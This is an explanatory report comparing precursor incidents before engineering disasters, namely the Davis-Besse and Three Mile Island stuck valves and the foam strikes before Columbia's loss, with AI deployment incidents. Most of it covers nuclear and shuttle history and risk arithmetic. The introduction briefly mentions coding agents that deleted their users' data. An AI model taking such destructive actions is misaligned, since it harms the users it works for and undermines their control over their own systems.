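# Precursor incidents before engineering disasters compared with AI deployment incidents

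## What a precursor event is and how the nuclear industry measures one

A precursor event completes part of the path to a later, worse accident. Investigators of large disasters often find them. Foam had struck space shuttles on earlier flights before a foam strike fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, and a valve had stuck open at one American nuclear plant eighteen months before the same failure wrecked a reactor at another. Disasters in nuclear power or aviation are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them. Smaller events on the same path are more common, so regulators and companies collect reports of them and try to work out how close each one came to disaster.

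Between 2016 and 2026, AI systems also had incidents, including fatal car crashes and coding agents that deleted their users' data. These might serve as the same kind of warning in two ways. They might indicate that the same failure will happen again, perhaps with worse results. They might also indicate that a catastrophic failure of a kind nobody has yet seen will happen, which is a larger claim and needs different evidence. Precursor analysis was developed around the first, narrower claim. The US nuclear industry has run a formal program of this analysis since 1979, and the two stuck valves show why it began.

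### One valve at two reactors

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. In these reactors, high-pressure water carries heat out of the core, and a partly steam-filled tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close again when it falls. If the valve sticks open, cooling water escapes through it. Operators can then stop the leak by closing a second valve, called the block valve, and emergency pumps can force more water in.

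On September 24, 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse cut the water supply to one of the steam generators, which take heat away from the reactor. The relief valve lifted nine times and then stuck open, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The emergency pumps started, but the operators shut them off because their gauge showed the water level in the pressurizer rising, which suggested there was too much water. The level was rising because water was surging up toward the open valve, while the system as a whole was losing water and pressure.

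The operators closed the block valve about 20 minutes after the valve stuck. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so the core was giving off little heat, and the loss of water did no damage.

Three Mile Island had neither advantage. At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, Unit 2 was running at 97 percent power when its feedwater pumps stopped. The relief valve opened within seconds, as it should have, but then failed to close. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the power holding it open had gone off. The emergency pumps started, the pressurizer level climbed, and within minutes the operators had shut down one pump and throttled the other. Nobody closed the block valve for two hours and 22 minutes. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again.

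The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny and often called the Kemeny Commission, investigated for six months. It concluded that the event would have been little more than a nuisance to the plant's owner if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

Between the two events, several people described the danger in writing. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, sent a memo on November 1, 1977, suggesting that the company advise its customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a blog history with little sympathy for the company, a colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out well. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency core cooling, sent a stronger memo, warning that the same event at full power could quite possibly have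 uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

The President's Commission found two more warnings from outside the company and described them as "disregarded." In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had analyzed how the level could rise while pressure fell more than a year before the accident. His analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither told the plants what their operators should do.

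The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) instead blames the managers of Davis-Besse, who learned from the event but, it says, shared nothing with anyone outside the plant. The Commission's findings contradict this. The reactor's maker and the regulator both investigated the event, so news of it did leave Davis-Besse, but it did not reach the control rooms where it would have been useful.

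### The terms

Industries and recent AI laws differ in how they define "accident", "incident" and "near miss". In this report, an accident is an unintended event that causes serious harm. Three Mile Island was an accident, even though the harm was mostly to the reactor itself. An incident is an unintended event in a system's operation or testing, whether or not it causes harm, so the stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were both incidents. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

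A safeguard is anything meant to stop an event from becoming an accident. The block valve and the emergency pumps were safeguards, and so was the training of the people who ran them. An exposure is one occasion on which the failure could occur. For the relief valve, each opening was an exposure, since each time the valve had to close again, and the Davis-Besse valve went through at least nine in a single event. (The NRC's "exposure period" is a different thing: the length of time for which a piece of equipment could not have done its job.)

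The terms "near miss" and "precursor" overlap but differ in meaning. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as a progression toward an accident that stops one event short. A precursor can occur much earlier in the progression. The NRC also calls events precursors before anyone knows whether an accident will follow, so most of them never lead to one.

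Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, describes an accident as a precursor plus some aggravating factors, minus some mitigating ones. At Davis-Besse, the missing aggravating factor was a core at high power, and the mitigating factor was a block valve closed in time. This formula is useful because it makes investigators ask what kept the outcome from being worse. Under it, an accident can also be a precursor to another accident. In January 2002, a woman died in a Connecticut operating room after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and within days a second woman died in the same room in the same way.

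### How the nuclear program rates an event

The idea of measuring precursors dates from 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, when a committee reviewing the first large study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyze real events the way the study had analyzed hypothetical ones. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident. The program's first report, published in 1982, reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

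A fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shows how the program works today. On March 21, 2024, a main transformer failed and burned, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, which left one of the plant's safety-related electrical circuits without outside power until an emergency diesel generator took over. The analysis went through these steps:

1. The plant's operator reported the event to the NRC, as federal law requires.
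2. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, compared the report with a list of warning features, such as a shutdown with complications or a failed safety system, and passed it on. About 85 percent of reports go no further than this.
3. An NRC analyst took the computer model of that plant, which maps the combinations of failures that would end in core damage and gives each pump, generator and operator action a probability of failing.
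4. The analyst entered what had really happened. The shutdown and the damaged transformer went in as certainties. Equipment that had worked kept its ordinary chance of failing, since it might not work next time.
5. The model added up every remaining path to core damage. The answer was about 6 chances in a million.

The nuclear industry measures a precursor event by its conditional probability of disaster, which is the chance that an event of that kind, once it has occurred, ends in disaster. Disaster here means core damage, which does not necessarily release much radiation.

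A reactor can also run for weeks with a broken part without having an emergency that requires it. For these cases the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For example, if a diesel generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. Faults that look minor in separate reports can be serious when they overlap. If the plant's other generator was in maintenance for five days of that month, the analyst treats those days separately because the plant had no backup generator.

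The usual threshold for a precursor is one chance in a million. An "important" precursor starts at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000, and the NRC reports the significant ones to Congress. When an event begins with something like a reactor shutdown, its rating must also reach the figure from the plant's own model for a lasting loss of both feedwater and the condenser, the plant's normal outlet for heat. That figure was 18 in a million for Waterford, so the fire, at 6 in a million, did not count as a precursor.

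The ratings cover an enormous range.

| Event | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | A worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of the unit's emergency core cooling | 4 in 10 |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Instruments lost power and falsely showed enough water in a steam generator, which boiled dry | 3 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Leaking coolant had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, and other safety equipment was degraded | 6 in 1,000 |
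| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | The relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |
| South Texas 1, July 2024 | The plant lost outside power, and its reactor shut down | 4 in 1,000,000 |

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, the latest at Davis-Besse in 2002. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports for 2024, of which 24 remained after the first screening and nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that had no event report. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC has since released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026), where a significant precursor would appear, lists no event at a commercial nuclear plant for fiscal 2025.

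The stuck valve of 1977 has the lowest rating that still counts as significant, yet it most resembles Three Mile Island. A low rating doesn't make an event safe to ignore, because outcomes with a one in 1,000 chance sometimes happen. The rating also depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it, and this case shows where a model can go wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a relief valve sticks open at full power, that operators fail to find the leak in time on 1 occasion in 20, and that the emergency pumps fail, or somebody wrongly stops them, on 1 occasion in 50. If core damage requires both failures and they are independent, its conditional probability given the stuck valve is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. At Three Mile Island they were not independent, because the same misunderstanding led the operators to miss the leak and cut the pumps. If operators who miss the leak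 also stop the pumps half the time, the probability is 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 40, which is 25 times higher even though the equipment is the same.

Equipment can also fail together. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically failed on the same signal because the same mechanism was binding in each. This happened twice within days, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand each time. The National Academy of Engineering counts finding such linked failures among the main uses of precursors. If two failures occur together more often than the model predicts, the model's assumption that they are independent is wrong.

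### From ratings to expected disasters

A rating describes one event. To get from there to the risk of a whole fleet, one multiplies:

expected disasters = number of events × conditional probability of disaster

The number of events is the number of exposures times the failure rate per exposure. If the events have different ratings, the expected number of disasters is the sum of their ratings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet of reactors has 20 stuck valves in ten years, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in core damage. The expected number of core damage accidents is 20 × 1/200, or 0.1 per decade, which is about one a century. If the fleet triples in size and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 0.3 per decade. If instead the operators get a clear instruction that cuts the conditional probability to 1 in 2,000, the figure falls to 0.01. A count of incidents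 would triple in the first case and stay at 20 in the second.

The nuclear record contains an example of the second case. The program's analysts used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2.3 severe core damage events per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). They found another 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, so precursors had not become rare, but the estimated rate for those years fell to 0.16 per 1,000. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protections and fewer coupled failures. Sattison also warns against reading long-term trends from the program's reports, because the program kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

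The formula can also be applied to the 36 events on the NRC's list of significant precursors that predate the accident at Three Mile Island. Their ratings add up to about 0.95, which implies roughly one expected core damage accident in that period, and there was one. This match is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because they date from after the accident, the NRC concedes that its early calculations may have overstated some events, and a single accident cannot confirm an average. The makeup of the total seems more informative, because it shows that a count of incidents is a poor measure of danger unless the incidents are also rated. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7 of the 0.95. Hunter finds a similar concentration in recent data, with two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 carrying about 65 percent of the total risk.

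Harmless outcomes are also hard to interpret. The National Academy of Engineering calls precursors "inherently ambiguous" because something went wrong, which suggests danger, but no accident followed, which suggests safety. In the invented fleet, where the conditional probability of disaster is 1 in 200, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 20 stuck valves leads to a disaster. A fleet ten times as dangerous, at 1 in 20, would still have about a 36 percent chance of avoiding disaster all 20 times. A clean record of that length therefore rules out very little, and people with such a record tend to find it more reassuring than they should.

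### When an event warns of a later disaster

Not every incident deserves to be called a warning. The following five conditions are a summary of precursor analysis, drawn from the nuclear program and the writing around it. No regulator has issued them as a standard. An event warns of a later disaster to the extent that:

1. the event and the disaster share a mechanism;
2. the system has not changed between them in a way that affects that mechanism;
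3. somebody knows the remaining steps from the event to the disaster;
4. somebody counts the exposures;
5. someone able to halt operation learns of the event in time.

A shared mechanism means more than a similar outcome. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had the same make of reactor, and the same valve stuck at both, but the closest link was that operators at both plants misread the same gauge and stopped the same pumps. By the NRC's rating, the candle fire at Browns Ferry came far nearer to melting a core than the Davis-Besse event did, but it would not have taught operators at Three Mile Island how to respond to a rising pressurizer level.

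A precursor's warning can become less relevant, or stop applying, when the system changes. Nobody changed the operators' instructions in the eighteen months after Davis-Besse, so the warning from the 1977 event still applied in 1979. In February 1980, less than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck at Crystal River, a Florida plant with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Most of a key set of instruments had failed or was giving inaccurate readings. This time the operator decided that there was too little information to justify stopping the emergency pumps and let them run. Some 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building, and the core stayed covered. The NRC still rates that event at 5 in 1,000, above Davis-Besse, because much else had gone wrong, but the operator did not repeat the mistake that the 1977 event had warned of. Change can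 also increase the risk, when a new design or a heavier workload removes a safeguard that used to work.

The nuclear method requires that the remaining steps to an accident be known. The journal Nuclear Safety (1993) describes precursors as events that "proceeded part-way on an identified path," and an analyst can only add up paths that are in the model. Dunn knew the rest of the path in February 1978 and wrote it down, but most of the profession apparently did not know it. Corcoran judged that few if any reactor engineers before the accident would have believed that operators could fail to recognize a stuck-open valve, or would cut the water supply to a reactor that was short of water. The difficulty is greater for newer technologies. The National Academy of Engineering acknowledges that a precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible where a system is immature or has no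 quantitative risk analysis. An incident can still show that something is wrong when the remaining steps are unknown, but nobody can attach a conditional probability to it.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of exposures as well as the number of failures. Three stuck valves in 30 openings call for a very different response from three in 30,000. The program's first analysts divided observed failures by an estimate of how often each system had been tested or called on. They could do this because the law requires American reactor operators to report failures, the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute." Few other industries have comparable reporting, and where reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that more people have started to report.

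Davis-Besse failed the last condition most plainly. The NRC had the power to shut down every reactor of that make until the operators had better instructions, and one of its own officials had described the hazard in writing. But the people who knew about the hazard could only write memos, and these led to no order or advice. Aviation had a similar case a few years earlier. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too soon and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in similar weather and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United alerted all of its own pilots, but no channel existed for alerting pilots at other airlines.

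## Foam strikes on earlier shuttle flights before the loss of Columbia

NASA's managers, unlike the control room operators who needed the warnings from Davis-Besse but never received them, knew about the foam. Pieces of insulation had struck the space shuttle repeatedly for two decades. Several of the managers who agreed to keep flying after a large piece came off in October 2002 also oversaw Columbia's last flight three months later.

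Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, on mission STS-107 (shuttle missions did not always fly in numerical order). A piece of foam hit the left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, the vehicle broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

### The tank, the ramps and the wing

The orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, rode to space attached to a large external tank. The tank held liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid oxygen at minus 297. Ice would have formed on a bare tank and could have broken off at launch and damaged the orbiter, so the tank's maker, Lockheed Martin, covered it with foam similar to hardware-store spray insulation. Machines sprayed most of the foam an inch or two thick. Workers shaped thicker, sloping pieces, called bipod ramps, by hand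 over the two fittings of the bipod, the forward strut that joined the orbiter to the tank.

The orbiter's aluminum frame could not survive the heat of re-entry unprotected. Tiles covered its underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, covered the front edges of the wings. The tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original requirements forbade the external fuel tank to shed debris, so the tiles and panels only had to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight falling an inch.

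The piece of foam that hit Columbia weighed less than two pounds, but it struck the wing at about 510 miles per hour because loose foam slows abruptly in the air while the shuttle keeps accelerating. At that speed the foam carried more than 14,000 foot-pounds of energy, over two million times the design limit, although a glancing blow delivers only part of that. Many shuttle managers had believed that foam could not hurt a spacecraft. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a leading-edge panel at a similar speed and knocked a hole in it more than a foot across. During reentry, a hole like that lets in gas hot enough to melt the aluminum inside the wing.

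### Six earlier losses of bipod foam

If NASA managers declared an unexpected event in flight an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific NASA organization had to resolve the problem before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified six flights before Columbia's last on which the left bipod ramp had lost foam.

| Flight | Foam lost | Noticed at the time? | How NASA classified it |
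|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Yes | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | A patch up to 28 inches across that reached into the ramp | Yes | Anomaly, closed after engineers added vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Yes | Two anomalies, closed for different reasons |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | No | None |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | No | None |
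| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Yes | An "action," not an anomaly |

After STS-7, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, but the launch paperwork did not mention correcting the foam. After STS-32R, engineers suspected that trapped gas had pushed the foam off, so they poked holes in the foam to let the gas out. The ramp shed foam again in 1992, and the Board's experiments later suggested that other mechanisms caused the foam loss.

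STS-50 returned with a nine-inch gouge in its tiles, the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk." The project responsible for the tank closed a separate anomaly report on the grounds that foam loss was not a safety issue. These positions contradict each other because NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that the program understood and tolerated, while something that was not a "safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat to the crew or vehicle.

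Nobody noticed the losses on STS-52 and STS-62 until after the accident, when the Board made NASA review its film. Only 72 of the shuttle's 113 flights had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp was intact. Seven of those 72 flights, or about 10 percent, had lost foam there, including Columbia's last. If the other 41 flights lost foam at the same rate, about four more losses went unseen.

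Five of the seven known bipod foam losses happened on Columbia, which at first made some investigators suspect that NASA had missed an obvious trend. Columbia probably had more known losses because more of its flights were photographed. It had carried a camera for photographing the tank after separation longer than most of the fleet had, and investigators had pictures of the bipod from 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30.

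Foam also came off other parts of the tank. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable film of the tank. Debris damaged the orbiter on every flight, and the Board concluded that foam probably caused most of the hits. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have struggled to clear Columbia for launch if they had known how much debris to expect.

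The nearest miss before 2003 came in December 1988, when insulating material from a booster's nose cap struck Atlantis on STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robot arm, and the commander, Hoot Gibson, was alarmed by what he saw. After landing, inspectors counted 707 marks and found one tile missing. A thick aluminum antenna cover happened to lie behind the gap, and Gibson told the Board that without it the heat might have burned through. NASA changed the booster material and closed the matter.

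In March 1992, on STS-45, something gouged a carbon panel on Atlantis's right wing. NASA recorded the cause as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris." Laboratory tests found man-made metal in the panel but did not establish where it came from. Whatever the cause, the gouges were a reason to doubt that the panels were as tough as managers later assumed.

NASA also had a risk estimate much like those the nuclear industry uses. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated the chance of losing an orbiter through failed tiles. They multiplied the probabilities that debris or a poor bond would loosen a tile, that neighboring tiles would follow, that heat would burn through the gap, and that the burn would disable something critical. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Debris accounted for roughly 40 percent of that, or about one lost orbiter in 2,500 flights.

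They also found that 85 percent of the risk came from 15 percent of the tiled area, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting that part. The Board judged that NASA never fully used the work. However, the estimate covered only the tiles, and Columbia's fatal damage was to a carbon panel.

### The October 2002 flight

Atlantis took off on STS-112 on October 7, 2002. After 33 seconds, at 12,500 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound, a 240-cubic-inch corner of the left bipod foam ramp came off. The piece missed the orbiter and hit the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank. It tore a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation and dented the cover of an electronics box.

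The group that reviewed launch film recommended that managers declare an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers decided against it at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, who ran the shuttle program, although NASA had treated every other loss of bipod foam it noticed as an anomaly. They instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. The action did not hold up the next launch. The answer was due on December 5, but the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. Managers later let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

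The Board had to infer why managers treated this strike differently. It thought that they had grown used to foam loss and that the schedule had probably influenced them too. NASA had staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004. That required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to collect a station crew who would pass their 180-day limit in orbit if the launch slipped beyond early December. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the employees.

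On October 31, managers met for the flight readiness review of STS-113, the formal meeting that cleared a shuttle for launch. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying. According to his slides, more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant bipod foam loss, and no foam had ever done damage that endangered a flight. He added that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. He concluded that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns."

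The ramp's design had in fact changed, and NASA's film showed six losses of bipod foam by then, though no one had checked it. Other points in the presentation were true but did not justify flying. For example, if the chance of losing foam had not changed, foam was as likely to come off on the next flight as on the earlier ones.

NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam. Its calculation covered 61 flights and left out the foam losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. It also treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. The 99 percent figure presumably came from one loss among 122 ramps, a rate of just under 1 percent. The Board's rate for the left ramp was about ten times higher.

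After NASA's associate administrator for safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the reasoning at the review, participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue." They thereby acknowledged that foam was a threat, but NASA changed nothing on the tank. STS-113 then launched at night, so no film shows whether its ramp lost foam. The documents for Columbia's readiness review contained no discussion of the October foam loss.

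Linda Ham attended the October review and did not question Smelser's case. She later chaired the team that managed STS-107. On January 21, with Columbia in orbit, she reread the slides and wrote to Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is." Her concern was largely about the next launch. If the reasoning for flying with foam loss was bad, NASA's rules would require it to fix the problem before that launch.

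### Decisions during Columbia's last flight

Film analysts spotted the strike on January 17, the day after launch. The foam had come from the left bipod ramp, and the Board estimated its volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, five times that of the October piece. No camera had a clear view of where it hit, and one that might have helped was out of focus because its lens was poorly maintained. The analysts had never seen such a large piece strike an orbiter so late in the climb. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to look into having the military photograph the wing in orbit.

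Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Their main tool was Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. Its developers had calibrated it on pieces of no more than three cubic inches, 400 times smaller than the foam that struck Columbia. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted that result because the formula usually overstated damage in small impacts and ignored the tile's tougher bottom layer. They may have been right about small impacts, but nobody had tested whether Crater also overstated damage in large ones.

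The engineers had a similar formula for the carbon panels, based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their possible trajectories the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would hold. They did no further analysis of the panels and spent most of their effort on the tiles.

The engineers made two more requests for photographs on January 21. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle systems integration, on behalf of employees on the assessment team. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

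The next morning Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning for pictures, and military staff began to identify equipment that could take them. When Ham learned of this, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images, and they said they did not. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

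According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. The Board later described a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

Members of the assessment team heard that the shuttle program would not seek pictures and took this as a refusal of their request. A contractor manager had told their other co-chair, Pam Madera, that only a "mandatory need" would change the decision. The team could not show such a need without better information about the damage, which they had hoped to get from the pictures. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible," but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The Board counted at least eight other occasions during the flight when someone might have discovered the damage.

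Managers received a written account of the danger. On January 22 Ham asked whether they could say that lost foam would never endanger the orbiter. Austin replied "NO" and explained that the program had repeatedly been unable to rule out a catastrophe from debris. He listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, wrote that a large enough piece could lead to the loss of the vehicle and crew if it hit any of 200 to 400 tile locations, out of 23,000 on the underside. But pieces of this size had hit the shuttle two or three times before and had only gouged the tiles, so he expected the same again.

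Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, told the managers' meeting on January 24 that the team had found a lot of uncertainty but no sign of a burn-through. Ham asked Schomburg, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" The official minutes omitted the discussion. The night before the meeting, a flight director had e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike, mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He told them that the same thing had happened on several other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

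### What six harmless losses can show

The earlier flights had all landed safely, and managers treated this as evidence that the next one would too. We can calculate how strong that evidence was.

Let p be the chance that a loss of bipod foam destroys the orbiter. Suppose that p is the same every time and that the outcome of one loss does not affect another. The chance that six losses in a row all turn out harmless is then (1 − p)⁶. To find the largest p that is compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

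p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

If each loss of bipod foam had a 39 percent chance of being fatal, six harmless losses in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The 39 percent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true risk could have been much lower. With a 1 percent chance of disaster per loss, six harmless losses in a row would happen 94 percent of the time. The record is consistent with both figures, but few managers would launch a shuttle if they thought the higher one was right.

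The limit depends on how many losses one counts.

| Harmless losses of bipod foam | Highest chance of disaster per loss that the record allows |
|---|---|
| 4 (those NASA noticed at the time) | 53% |
| 6 (all those now known before STS-107) | 39% |
| 10 (adding about four that no camera caught) | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show from experience alone that a foam loss carried no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, NASA would have needed almost 3,000 harmless losses, or about 30,000 flights at one loss per ten flights. Smelser's broader claim, that no foam had done dangerous damage in 112 flights, has the same weakness. By the same formula, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 2.6 percent per flight, or about 1 in 38.

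The calculation assumes that the six losses were alike, but they ranged from a scrap the size of a finger to a piece more than two feet long. The foam on STS-112 hit a booster instead of the orbiter. It also came off at 33 seconds, when the shuttle was slower than it would be at 82 seconds, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of its speed. The ramp's design also changed over those flights. If most of the earlier pieces were too small or too slow to break a panel, their harmless outcomes gave very little information about a large, fast one. In that case, even the 39 percent limit is too low for the foam that hit Columbia.

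Instead of relying on the count, NASA could have fired large blocks of foam at a carbon panel before 2003, as investigators did afterward. Engineers had never tested Crater with large pieces because they did not believe anything so big could hit the orbiter, and they did not reconsider when large pieces of foam began to come off.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" means the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier ones did no harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied the term to foam shedding. The design requirements said that the tank must shed no debris. NASA never relaxed this requirement, even though no flight met it, but people at the agency came to describe the failures in milder terms.

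In 1981, engineers regarded debris as a reason not to launch. By 1990, officials at a readiness review were treating foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning it mattered because workers had to repair tiles between flights. In 1992, one office accepted the damage as a risk, and NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before resolving the previous flight's foam anomaly. In 1993, officials closed two more foam anomalies as "in-family," NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood. In October 2002, managers stopped declaring foam loss an anomaly.

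NASA normally required someone to show that a shuttle was safe, but in January 2003 the Debris Assessment Team had to show that Columbia was in danger before managers would order pictures. To do so, the team would also have had to contradict a review that many of the same people had attended less than three months earlier. The Board saw a close parallel with the damaged seals that NASA had tolerated before Challenger broke apart in 1986.

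The engineers worked to reduce the foam shedding, although the term can make the process sound like neglect. After foam damaged Columbia unusually badly in November 1997, they traced the extra shedding to a new chemical in the foam and spent nine flights thinning and venting the foam. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level." The Board pointed out that this was the level of earlier flights. The engineers had solved the new problem, but shedding was now being compared with earlier flights instead of with the requirement.

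Grounding a vehicle over every departure from its design would be impractical, since many are harmless. The Board specifically criticized NASA for having a process to redo a hazard analysis when a design changed but not when a problem kept recurring. In October 2002, managers consulted a debris analysis that dated from the STS-50 flight ten years earlier.

### Experiments on near misses

The shuttle managers were under schedule pressure and worked in an organization where dissent was difficult, so it is hard to tell from their case alone whether the harmless outcomes themselves made them less cautious. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested for this effect with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure.

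In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager's decisions on a mission and then rated the manager. Each participant received a version in which the mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Participants had apparently treated the near miss as a success and given the manager credit for luck. If an organization does the same, a manager whose project barely survives has little reason to change anything.

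In one study, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph describing a near miss. People in that group chose a riskier option more often than people in the other group because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, and perhaps a reason to take more risk, but several harmless outcomes can still leave the danger unacceptably high. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that losing foam from the bipod has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of destroying the orbiter, for an average of 10.5 percent. After six harmless losses, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 5 percent. The engineer has good reason to worry less, but a 5 percent chance of losing a crew is still far too high.

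Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that it did not account for their results, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while a probability estimate comes from applying rules, so a good outcome can change the feeling without changing the estimate. If they are right, giving managers an accurate probability will not be enough to keep them cautious.

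Later studies found the effect outside spaceflight. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that information about past near misses could make people less inclined to protect themselves against a hurricane. But Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA could have become less or more cautious after the missing tile on STS-27R, depending on whether people remembered the safe landing or the lucky position of the aluminum plate.

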